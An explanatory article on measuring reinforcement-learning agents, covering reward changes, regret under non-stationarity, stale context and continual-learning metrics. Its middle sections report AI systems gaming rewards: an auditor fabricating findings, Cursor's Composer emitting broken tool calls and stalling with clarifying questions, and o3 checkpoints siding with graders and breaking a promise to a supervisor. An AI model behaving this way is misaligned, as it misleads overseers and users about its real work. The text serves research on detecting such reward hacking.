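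The reward function may also change during training. Cursor monitored the model for new behaviors and occasionally added rewards to correct them, for instance after it began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments. Suppose a new penalty subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every attempt with such a comment, and half the attempts have one. The average reward immediately falls by 0.05, although the agent has not changed. As the comments disappear, the average rises by 0.05, even if the agent solves no more tasks. Average rewards from before and after the revision are therefore not directly comparable. Developers can make them comparable by rescoring the earlier attempts with the new reward function, if they kept them, but the rescored curve still measures reward rather than how well the agent achieves the intended goal.

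### Reward hacking

Because training changes the agent to increase the reward, it also favours behaviour that earns more reward than its contribution to the goal justifies. The problems described so far would arise even if the agent's behaviour had no effect on how well the reward measures the goal.

A high training reward can partly be luck. Suppose 100 versions of an agent are equally good, and each one's reward differs from its true quality by a random error with a standard deviation of one point. A developer who keeps the version with the highest reward will on average overrate it by about 2.5 points. Running the same test again on that version removes this bias. But if the version scores well because of a loophole in the reward, the loophole will still be there in the new run, so the developer needs a different measure.

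Reward hacking means gaining reward in a way that defeats what the reward was meant to measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described the best-known early example, in which a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of racing. The agent had no notion of reward and didn't need one, because training makes any behaviour more frequent if high reward follows it, whether or not the designer intended it.

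Language-model agents have more ways to raise their reward without doing the task well. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then tried a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted a behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both rewards by making up alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. To a designer who watched only these rewards, it would have appeared to be improving. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and drew half the training cases from models with nothing to find. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality on a held-out evaluation, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and still seldom accused harmless models.

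### Lifetime reward as the objective

There is a serious case for using training reward as the final measure. Sutton and Javed, who proposed the big world hypothesis, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). Such an agent never finishes training, so it has no final policy to freeze and test, and everything it does while learning affects its owner. A fall down the stairs damages a robot vacuum cleaner whether a random action or a bad policy caused it. A robot that takes eight months to learn the flat also serves its owner worse over the year than one that takes a week, even if both clean equally well by December. On this view, the objective is reward over the agent's whole life, and testing a frozen copy measures a policy that nobody will use.

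Sharma and colleagues largely agree, calling continuing evaluation the "oracle metric" for agents that operate continually in dynamic environments. In their view, deployed-policy evaluation is useful when a task takes many attempts to learn and nobody can provide the resets during use. Continuing evaluation suits a robot that sorts rubbish, which can learn on the job because it always has another item to try.

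This argument answers the objection about exploration and delay, because both cause the owner real losses. It only partly answers the objection about changing tasks. If a flat becomes harder to clean, the fall in reward is a real loss, but it doesn't show that the cleaner has become worse. The win rate in self-play also remains uninformative. The argument doesn't address helper terms or reward hacking, because it assumes that the reward measures what the owner wants.

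That assumption can be written down. Let u be the value of each step to the owner, and suppose the reward is

r = c·u + d + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where c is a positive constant, d is any constant, and Φ is a bounded score for how promising a state is, so the last two terms reward progress from state s to state s′. Over h steps, the gains and losses of Φ cancel except at the two ends:

Σ r = c Σ u + d·h + Φ(s_h) − Φ(s_0)

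When divided by h, the two Φ terms go to zero as h grows. In the limit, the agent's average reward is c times its average value to the owner, plus d, so lifetime reward ranks any two agents in the right order even with the helper terms included.

The vacuum cleaner's reward of +1 for every patch it cleans doesn't have this form. If 50 patches become dirty each day, a good cleaner earns 50 a day, but one that repeatedly empties its dustbin onto the carpet and cleans up again can earn 500 every day. Continuing evaluation with this reward would rank the worst cleaner at the top, however long the test ran. A reward of −1 per step for every patch that is still dirty would remove the advantage of dumping dirt.

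### Live training at Cursor

Cursor has put this kind of learning into commercial use, with real users supplying the reward. It began with Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

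0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to make a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. Every 1.5 to 2 hours, Cursor released a new version and collected data on it. The model that it released in September 2025 made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer.

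Acceptance rate is still only a stand-in for usefulness. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub reports that focusing heavily on the acceptance rate of its tool Copilot could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It therefore added other targets, including how many of the accepted characters users kept.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe similar training for Cursor's Composer, which edits files, runs commands and talks to the user. They argue that a simulator can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer. Cursor therefore deploys a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of interaction (a token is a short piece of text), turns users' responses into rewards and updates the network. It then runs the new version on separate tests and releases it if there is no significant decline.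 The cycle takes about five hours.

Composer reads files and runs programs through commands known as tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Because of this flaw in the reward, Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues call these broken calls deliberate, but training could produce them without any plan on the model's part, because a failure lowered the reward only when the call was valid.

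An invented example shows how this raises the logged reward. Suppose Composer gets +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and completes 60 tasks out of 100, for an average reward of 0.2. If it emits a broken call on 30 of the 40 tasks it fails, those 30 examples are dropped and the average over the other 70 is 50/70, or 0.71, though users still get 60 finished tasks. Cursor fixed the flaw by counting broken calls as negative examples, which here would return the average to 0.2 before the agent had changed. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they found the problem.

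The other flaw was harder to see, because a good assistant does ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. The reward never stopped favouring this, and without a correction the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function. Zero reward for doing nothing had suited Cursor Tab, where an unwanted suggestion is a nuisance, but it didn't suit Composer, whose users had asked for something.

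Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. This is better evidence than a training curve, because real users tried both versions and the test used the same measures for each. However, the first two improvements are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

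The first figure would also not have shown the problem with clarifying questions. Suppose Composer receives 70 easy requests, where users keep 90 per cent of its edits, and 30 risky ones, where they keep 40 per cent. Users keep 75 of the 100 edits. If Composer asks a question in place of every risky edit, they keep 63 of 70, so the share kept rises from 75 to 90 per cent even though Composer has done less useful work. The edit rate did reveal this, but dissatisfied messages might not have, since a user may answer a polite question without complaint.

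Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulator gets a higher score, whereas people who need working code notice when they don't get it, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. The argument has some merit, since a program that has only memorised the expected answers may pass a simulator's test, but a user who runs it on new data will soon find that it doesn't work.

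The company's own examples support the argument only weakly. Users presumably saw the tasks with broken tool calls fail, but the system discarded those examples, so the reward never reflected their experience. Cursor noticed the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring a separate metric. Jackson and colleagues are correct that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model, but in both cases the reward did not capture it. Users are also poor judges of some faults. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months.

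A developer who trains in a simulator can use an outside reference too, and Cursor has one. Its internal benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from its engineers' real coding sessions and measures code quality and the agent's behaviour as well as correctness. Every new version of Composer must pass this benchmark, among other tests, before release. But Cursor can release a version as often as every five hours, so the benchmark could influence nearly five decisions a day. Versions that happen to suit the benchmark are more likely to be released, so Cursor will gradually select for that too. An occasional test that plays no part in these decisions would be a useful check.

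### Models that follow the grader

A language model may learn to pursue reward in general rather than exploit a particular loophole. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. For example, a reward-seeking coding model could cheat on the tests but writes honest code because it expects a grader to catch it. It earns the same training reward as a model that simply does what its developers want. The two behave differently only when what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want.

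Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such conflicts artificially. They took a model and trained it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy read the reverse. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies the same tasks. If R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often a model shows feature f when the grader wants it and the developer doesn't, their basic measure is

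R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. The documents had to describe the grader and users as having opposite wishes, since a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

The method was tested on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. In most cases, the measure identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. This may be because the original model already favoured the grader.

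They then applied the method to four saved versions, or checkpoints, from one training run of OpenAI's model o3, before any safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another in pairs. This took 36 separately trained copies per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader against each of the other three rose from the early to the late checkpoints. Its choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others.

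In another experiment, the model had to choose between honesty and finishing its task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete the task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. With these preferences swapped, it did so 9 per cent of the time. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the run. This difference is more informative than the individual rates, because documents about honesty seem to have made both checkpoints more honest overall. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

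Only the late checkpoint's belief about the grader is different, but to an evaluator it looks like a policy whose rules have changed. An evaluator who tested it under a grader that rewards honesty would have judged it mostly honest. A separate test is not a complete safeguard, because a reward-seeking model may treat the test as another grader.

Training that rewards cheating also seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. On one choice of coding style, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

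It is still unclear how common reward-seeking is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the o3 result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The o3 checkpoints all come from one run, so they show that reward-seeking can grow during training, not that it always does.

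Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let researchers use measurements to compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training environments make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and uses a simple mathematical model to show why. Suppose an agent reasons about the reward in a fraction p of its attempts. Those attempts earn a on average and the others earn b, so its expected reward is pa + (1−p)b. If training adjusts the log-odds of p, the upward push is proportional to p(1−p)(a−b). Reasoning about the reward therefore becomes more common when a is greater than b, but very slowly at first if p is small.

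If 10,000 training updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, a skill that is useful in only one environment gets 100 updates, while a habit that carries over to all of them can benefit from all 10,000. In the model's simulations, reward-seeking needs more environments to prevail when it is rarer at the start. The outcome depends on assumptions that may not hold in real training, above all that reasoning about reward increases reward more at first and carries over more easily than ordinary skills do.

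If the hypothesis is right, it complicates the usual remedy for overfitting, which is to make training more varied. In CoinRun, training on thousands of extra levels nearly closed the performance gap between training levels and new ones. Extra variety could do the same for a language-model agent while also making it more attentive to graders. Its score on new tasks would not show this as long as the grader for those tasks rewarded what the developers wanted.

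## Measures of performance while the environment changes

Suppose an evaluator has a reliable measure of how well an agent does at every step, separate from the signal the agent trains on. From here on, "reward" means that measure. Plotting reward over time gives a curve, which the evaluator has to reduce to a few numbers. The choice of numbers can determine which agent ranks higher.

Two hypothetical agents each run for 1,000 steps. The environment changes at step 500, and a different policy becomes best, but the best policy earns a reward of 1.0 per step both before and after the change. Agent A has a fixed policy that earns 0.95 per step before the change and 0.30 after it. Agent B keeps learning and exploring, so it earns only 0.80 per step before the change. Its reward then drops to 0.20, rises linearly back to 0.80 over 100 steps, and stays there.

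### Average reward and regret

Over a run of T steps, continuing evaluation gives the lifetime average reward

average = (1/T) Σ r_t

where r_t is the reward at step t. A collects 475 before the change and 150 after it, which makes 625, or 0.625 a step. B collects 400 before the change, 50 during its climb and 320 afterwards, which makes 770, or 0.770 a step. The average needs only a log of rewards, but it hides when the agent earned them and doesn't show how much reward was available.

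Regret adds that information by comparing the agent with something better. Static regret uses the best single policy for the whole period:

static regret = max_π Σ r_t(π) − Σ r_t

where r_t(π) is what policy π would have earned at step t. Suppose the best policy for either half earns 0.30 a step in the other half, and no other single policy does better overall. The comparator then earns 500 + 150 = 650. A's static regret is only 25, which makes it look almost perfect, because the comparator fails in the same way for half the run. B's is −120, because B can change its policy and the comparator can't. Static regret is informative if the operator can only install one policy and leave it alone, since it shows how close A is to the best such choice.

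Dynamic regret lets the comparator change with the environment:

dynamic regret = Σ r*_t − Σ r_t

where r*_t is the reward of the best policy for the environment as it is at step t. This comparator earns 1,000, so A's dynamic regret is 375 and B's is 230. A loses 25 before the change and 350 after it. B loses 0.20 a step throughout, which adds up to 200, and another 30 while it recovers. A single total of 230 doesn't distinguish the permanent cost of B's way of working from the cost of the change, so an evaluator should plot how regret builds up as well.

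### Recovery time and the area under the curve

Recovery time measures how long the damage lasts. Run and Ding give a formula that amounts to

recovery time = min { k ≥ 0 : Σ r_{τ+k+i} ≥ α Σ r*_{τ+k+i} }

where the environment changes at step τ, both sums run over a window of w steps (i = 0 to w−1), and α is the fraction of the best achievable reward that counts as recovery. The window smooths out noise. With w = 1 and α = 0.75, B recovers in 92 steps and A never does. With α = 0.9, neither recovers. With α = 0.25, A has recovered immediately, because it never fell below 0.30, while B needs 9 steps. A recovery time therefore means little without its threshold.

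The formula also doesn't account for how far an agent's performance falls. An agent that dropped only to 0.70 and passed 0.75 after 92 steps would have the same recovery time as B. The formula uses the first time the agent reaches the threshold, so a brief success counts as recovery even if the agent then gets worse again.

The area under the curve after a change takes the depth of the fall into account:

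area = Σ r_{τ+k}, for k = 0 to K−1

Over the 100 steps after the change, A earns 30 and B about 50. But over the first 20 steps, A earns 6 and B about 5, and B's total passes A's only after a little more than 30 steps. The length K should therefore depend on the application, for example on how soon an operator could step in. The area leaves out everything before the change, so it doesn't count A's better performance in the first half.

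If earlier conditions return, the evaluator can compare how long the agent takes to recover on each visit. Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, point out that algorithms that restart after every change must relearn from scratch when an earlier environment returns. Their own algorithm stores a policy for each environment and tries to detect which one is current. They therefore report its detection delay, its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) and its recall (the share of real changes that it detected) alongside its reward. These measures distinguish an agent that detects a change late from one that detects it immediately but learns slowly. They apply only to agents that signal when they detect a change.

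### How the rate of change affects the ranking

B's lead depends on when the change happens. If it comes at step c, A's total is

0.95c + 0.30(1,000 − c) = 300 + 0.65c

B's total is 0.80 × 1,000 − 30 = 770 whenever the change comes, as long as 100 steps remain for it to recover. A's total, 300 + 0.65c, is higher than B's if the change comes after about step 723. With a change at step 800, A earns 820, even though neither agent has become better or worse at the task.

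Very frequent changes can also favour the frozen agent, because B has too little time between them to benefit from what it has learned. Suppose the environment switches between the two conditions every L steps, and B has to recover from 0.20 each time. A earns 0.95 and 0.30 in turn, an average of 0.625. B loses 30 at every switch, so if L is at least 100 its average is 0.80 − 30/L, which is higher than A's only if L is above about 171. A test with a single schedule of changes can't show this, so evaluators should run the same agents at several rates.

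### The variation budget and unavoidable regret

Even an ideal learner loses some reward after an unannounced change, because it has to find out what changed. Researchers have worked out how small this loss can be for bandits, the simplest reinforcement-learning problems, which have only one state. At each step, the agent chooses one of K actions, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total amount of change with a variation budget V. If μ_t(k) is the average reward of arm k at step t, they require

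Σ max_k |μ_{t+1}(k) − μ_t(k)| ≤ V

A sudden drop in one arm's mean reward from 0.9 to 0.4 uses 0.5 of the variation budget V, and so does a decline of 0.001 per step over 500 steps. For a bandit with K arms and T steps, the lowest dynamic regret that any algorithm can guarantee is provably of the order of (KV)^{1/3} T^{2/3}, apart from a factor logarithmic in K.

The argument for a fixed number of arms divides the T steps into blocks of n steps. In each block, one randomly chosen arm is better than the others by a small amount ε. After n tries, an estimate of an arm's average reward is wrong by about 1/√n. If ε is also about 1/√n, the agent can't reliably identify the good arm before the block ends. It loses about nε = √n per block, or T/√n over T/n blocks. Shorter blocks increase the loss, but each new block uses ε of the budget V, so (T/n)(1/√n) can't exceed V. The shortest possible block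 is therefore n = (T/V)^{2/3}, and the loss is V^{1/3} T^{2/3}.

For a million steps and a budget of 1, this means blocks of 10,000 steps and a loss of around 10,000, or 1 per cent of the highest possible reward. In a bandit that never changes, good algorithms lose only about √T, which is 1,000. A budget of 1,000 raises the loss to about 100,000. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the loss, and the average loss per step does not shrink toward zero.

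An algorithm can come close to the limit by discarding or discounting old observations. Besbes and colleagues' Rexp3 runs a standard bandit method and restarts it at fixed intervals. Long intervals leave it with outdated estimates and short ones with too few observations, so it uses the budget to set their length. In *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, Wei and Srivastava (2021) prove that periodic resets, a sliding window of recent observations and a gradual discount on old ones all achieve the best possible order of regret. In Besbes and colleagues' simulations, with a fixed budget and up to 40,000 steps, Rexp3's regret grew as T to the power 0.70, close to the predicted 0.67. When the budget grew as √T, the exponent was 0.92, compared with a predicted 0.83, so the formula is only a rough guide for runs of this length.

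Worst-case bounds on dynamic regret require some limit on how the environment changes. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) cites a 2015 result that such bounds are unattainable without further assumptions. For example, suppose a coin toss decides at every step which of two arms gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Over T steps, every agent collects T/2 on average, while the comparator, which always picks the better arm, collects T.

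The variation budget can exaggerate the difficulty, though. If the rewards of all arms rise and fall together, every swing uses some of the budget, but the best arm stays the same. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, count only S, the number of times the best arm changes. Their algorithm doesn't require S as an input, and its regret is of order √(KT(S+1)), up to logarithmic factors.

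In a Markov decision process, a change can also affect where actions lead. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, therefore use two budgets. B_r adds up the largest change in expected reward from each step to the next, and B_p does the same for the transition probabilities, using the L1 distance from the simulation lemma. Leaving out logarithms and the numbers of states and actions, their algorithm's dynamic regret is at most of the order of

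D (B_r + B_p)^{1/4} T^{3/4}

where D is the diameter, the longest expected time that an agent needs to get from one state to another by the best route. A simple sliding window, which works for bandits, can fail here. Observations from different times can combine into a model in which some states seem to take about as many steps to reach as there are observations in the window, although every environment the agent has met was easy to cross. Cheung and colleagues prevent this by making the algorithm consider a wider range of transition probabilities than sampling error alone would justify.

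Changes in transitions can also reduce performance much more than changes in rewards. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) gives a lower bound for tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. The bound depends on Δ_c + B²Δ_P, where Δ_c and Δ_P are the budgets for changes in costs and transitions, and B is the highest expected cost of reaching the goal with the best policy. If B is 10, one unit of change in the transitions adds as much to this sum as 100 units of change in the costs. An evaluator who reports one combined figure for the amount of change would hide this difference.

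### Guarantees for an unknown amount of change

Rexp3 requires the budget in advance, which designers rarely know. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) proposed MASTER, which does not require it. MASTER schedules copies of a learning algorithm over different lengths of time and restarts when their results suggest a change. They gave its dynamic regret as the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^{1/3} T^{2/3}, where L is the number of changes and Δ is their total size. The result covered bandits and Markov decision processes and became the standard in the field.

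Later papers found problems with MASTER. Gerogiannis (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, proved that its test for changes doesn't trigger in runs of practical length, so the method behaves much like one that restarts at random. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, calculated that in tabular Markov decision processes the test needs at least 1.4 × 10^19 episodes before it can trigger. They also found an error in MASTER's proof that they could not repair: the proof conditions on an event that changes a probability but continues to use the original value.

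Their replacement, DARLING, occasionally inserts a probing episode in which the agent acts at random. It uses these episodes only to check whether rewards or transitions have shifted, and restarts the learner if they have. Gerogiannis and colleagues also proved the first lower bound on regret for abrupt changes in such processes. With N changes in T episodes, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(NT), ignoring the dependence on the size of the environment. DARLING matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, provided the changes are far enough apart and the probes can reach the parts of the environment that may have changed.

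*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that low noise makes an arm's value easier to estimate, but even without noise the agent must return to arms that may have improved while it wasn't using them. Regret can also be higher when an algorithm isn't given the amount of change (the budget). On one family of noiseless bandits, in which an arm may improve once, no single algorithm can match all the algorithms that are given the correct budget. In the worst case, its regret is greater by a factor of order (T/K)^{1/4}, which is about 10 for K = 10 arms and T = 100,000 steps. An evaluator who compares an algorithm that knows the budget with one that doesn't should therefore expect a gap even if both are equally well designed.

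### Stale records in the context window

Regret and recovery time show that an agent adapts slowly but not why. For an agent that adapts through its context window while its parameters stay frozen, one possible cause is that it still relies on records from before the change. Run and Ding propose a measure of this called stale-context sensitivity:

sensitivity = J(valid) − J(valid + stale)

J is the agent's return with a given set of records in its context. Valid records come from the current environment, and stale records come from the old one and no longer apply.

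To measure how old records affect an agent after the rules change, the tester collects successful records under the old rules, then changes the rules without changing how the observations look. The tester then runs the same frozen model from the same situations with an empty context, with only new records, and with the same new records plus old ones. A further control uses the agent's own history, cut off at the moment of change. The contexts should otherwise match, with neutral padding to make up any difference in length. Run and Ding recommend using old records that were very successful under the old rules, because an agent can easily ignore weak ones.

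Suppose agent B works this way, and the tester cuts off its old history. If B then climbs back to 0.80 in 20 steps, it loses 6 instead of 30 after the change, so the old records account for 24 of the 30. If it still takes 100 steps, the old records aren't the problem, and B may be exploring badly. The tester can also vary the amount of old history while keeping the new evidence the same. If recovery takes longer as the old history grows, the old records are outweighing the new ones.

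Low sensitivity is not always good. An agent that uses only its last few records has a sensitivity of about zero, and only a test that ends by restoring the original environment, as Run and Ding suggest, can show what the agent has lost by discarding older records. Sensitivity can also be negative, because old records may still help. For instance, if only the reward has changed, a robot vacuum cleaner's old floor plan is still correct. The tester also has to know when the change happened and which records it made invalid, which is simple in a constructed test but much harder with a product in use.

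### Measuring without an oracle

Dynamic regret and recovery time both require r*_t, the reward of the best policy for the current environment. A simulator's designer may be able to supply this figure, but in an open environment nobody knows it.

This objection matters less for ranking agents. If two agents faced the same conditions, the comparator's total reward cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one regret from the other. A's dynamic regret is 145 greater than B's because its total reward is 145 lower, whatever the best policy would have earned. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly treats minimising dynamic regret as analogous to maximising total reward.

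The cancellation fails if the comparator starts from the state each agent has reached, as in Run and Ding's formula for dynamic regret. If the robot vacuum cleaner falls down the stairs, even the best policy can't clean the upper floor from there, so the robot's regret stops growing after its worst mistake. The evaluator also still needs the oracle to judge how much an agent could improve, or to compare agents that worked in different conditions. For example, if A worked in January and B in July, their totals reflect the season as well as their skill.

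A large dynamic regret doesn't prove that an agent adapts badly, because the measure compares the agent with an oracle that may have information no agent could have had. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example with two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability of 0.8. The second either always pays 1 or never does, and a fair coin toss may reset it at each step. An oracle that knows the current setting earns an average of 0.9 a step, since it gets 1 half the time and 0.8 otherwise. If the coin is tossed at every step, an agent can't learn the current setting from past rewards, so the best it can do is always pick the first arm and earn an average of 0.8. Its dynamic regret is then 0.1 a step, or 100 over 1,000 steps.

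Theorists use approximations too. For each step, Cheung and colleagues calculate the best long-run average reward possible if the environment stayed as it was at that step forever. They use the sum of these averages as their comparator. The sum generally differs from the most an agent could earn in the changing environment, but they prove that it can't fall short of that maximum by more than their regret bound already allows.

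Computing the oracle can take a long time even for someone who knows exactly what changed. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, consider a change to just two transition probabilities of a single action. In the worst case, updating even a rough estimate of the best achievable return takes time almost proportional to the product of the numbers of states, actions and steps. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Updating the estimate after adding a new action is much easier. Practical problems may be easier than the worst case, but computing the oracle may still take too long, even with a simulator.

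Evaluators therefore often have to use a substitute. The table shows how far each agent falls short of several possible comparators in the two-agent example.

| Comparator | Comparator's total | A's shortfall | B's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True best policy | 1,000 | 375 | 230 |
| Retrained specialist earning 0.90 | 900 | 275 | 130 |
| Better of A and B at each step | 846 | 221 | 76 |
| Agent's own level before the change | 950 for A, 800 for B | 325 | 30 |

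A retrained specialist is an agent that trains at length on each version of the environment. It rarely finds the best policy, so regret measured against it is usually too small. But it practises on the new conditions before the comparison starts, which a deployed agent can't do, so part of the remaining gap may be unavoidable. To train the specialist, the evaluator needs a copy of the new environment that stays fixed for long enough. If the environment drifts continuously, the specialist is out of date by the time it finishes training.

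The best known agent is an easier standard to compute, because the evaluator only has to run the available agents and take the best result at each point. If all the agents share a weakness, the comparison won't reveal it. The standard also rises whenever somebody adds a stronger agent, so the evaluator has to recalculate old regrets before comparing them with new ones. Taking the best result also favors lucky runs, which sets the standard too high and overstates regret unless the evaluator measures the chosen agent again on fresh runs.

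An agent's own earlier performance is often the only comparator available for a product in use, but it favours agents that were poor to begin with. An agent that earned 0.30 throughout would have no shortfall, although it would collect only 300. Since each agent has a different standard, the comparator no longer cancels out when two agents' shortfalls are compared, and the gap between A and B grows from 145 to 295. This comparator also doesn't show whether the agent got worse or the environment got harder. If the change had reduced the best achievable reward to 0.30, A would have been performing perfectly after step 500 but would still show a shortfall of 325.

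## Task sequences and unannounced changes as tests

Recovery time and dynamic regret are much easier to measure when the tester makes the change. Researchers mostly use two methods. In a task sequence, the agent trains on one task after another while the tester keeps measuring its performance on all of them. In a novelty test, the tester waits until the agent performs steadily on one task, then changes the environment without telling the agent.

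### Scoring a task sequence

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner trains on a wooden floor, then on carpet, then on tiles. After each stage, the tester freezes a copy of the policy and measures its success rate on all three floors. The results, invented here, form a matrix:

| After training on | Tested on wood | Tested on carpet | Tested on tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Carpet | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
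| Tiles | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Write a(i, j) for the success rate on task j after training on task i, and N for the number of tasks. Forgetting is the drop on a task between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence:

F_j = a(j, j) − a(N, j)

Forgetting is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 for wood, 0.30 for carpet and 0 for tiles. Backward transfer is the same quantity with the opposite sign, so it is positive if later training improves an earlier skill. Comparing only the success rate right after training on a task with the rate at the end of the sequence can hide some forgetting. Success on wood fell from 0.90 to 0.40 while the robot trained on carpet, then rose to 0.60 while it trained on tiles.

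Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks help the agent to learn a new one. The matrix doesn't contain enough information for this, because the tester needs the whole learning curve. If A_j is the agent's average success rate during its training on task j, and B_j is the average for an agent that learns the task from scratch, then

FT_j = (A_j − B_j) / (1 − B_j)

If a robot that starts from scratch averages 0.50 on tiles and an experienced robot averages 0.60, forward transfer is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20. The highest possible value is 1, but a robot that learns far worse than one starting from scratch can score below −1.

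*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) used these definitions for a simulated robot arm. The arm trained on ten tasks, such as hammering, closing a window and unplugging a peg, and then on the same ten again, with a million steps on each. The table gives averages over 20 seeds for four of the methods compared in the paper.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
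|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (simply keep training) | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| EWC (penalise changes to parameters that earlier tasks relied on) | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet (freeze part of the network after each task) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory (keep training on all past experience) | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

After training on all twenty tasks, the fine-tuned agent scored about the same as an agent that can do only the last one. Perfect Memory forgot little because it had not learned much to begin with, so a low forgetting score is informative only alongside the success rate. EWC retained its old skills but learned new tasks more slowly than an agent trained from scratch.

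Wołczyk and colleagues also estimated how much forward transfer was possible. They trained the arm on every pair of tasks and, for each task in the sequence, picked the earlier task that helped most. An agent that remembered everything useful should reach a forward transfer of about 0.46, and no method came close. Forward transfer was lower on the second pass through the sequence than on the first, although the agent had already trained on every task. For fine-tuning, it fell from 0.32 to 0.08.

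PackNet's result depends on information that Continual World supplies but a flat doesn't. The method needs the total number of tasks and the identity of the current one, even during the test. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) also reports that the benchmark's original tasks had errors in their reward functions, which a later version corrected.

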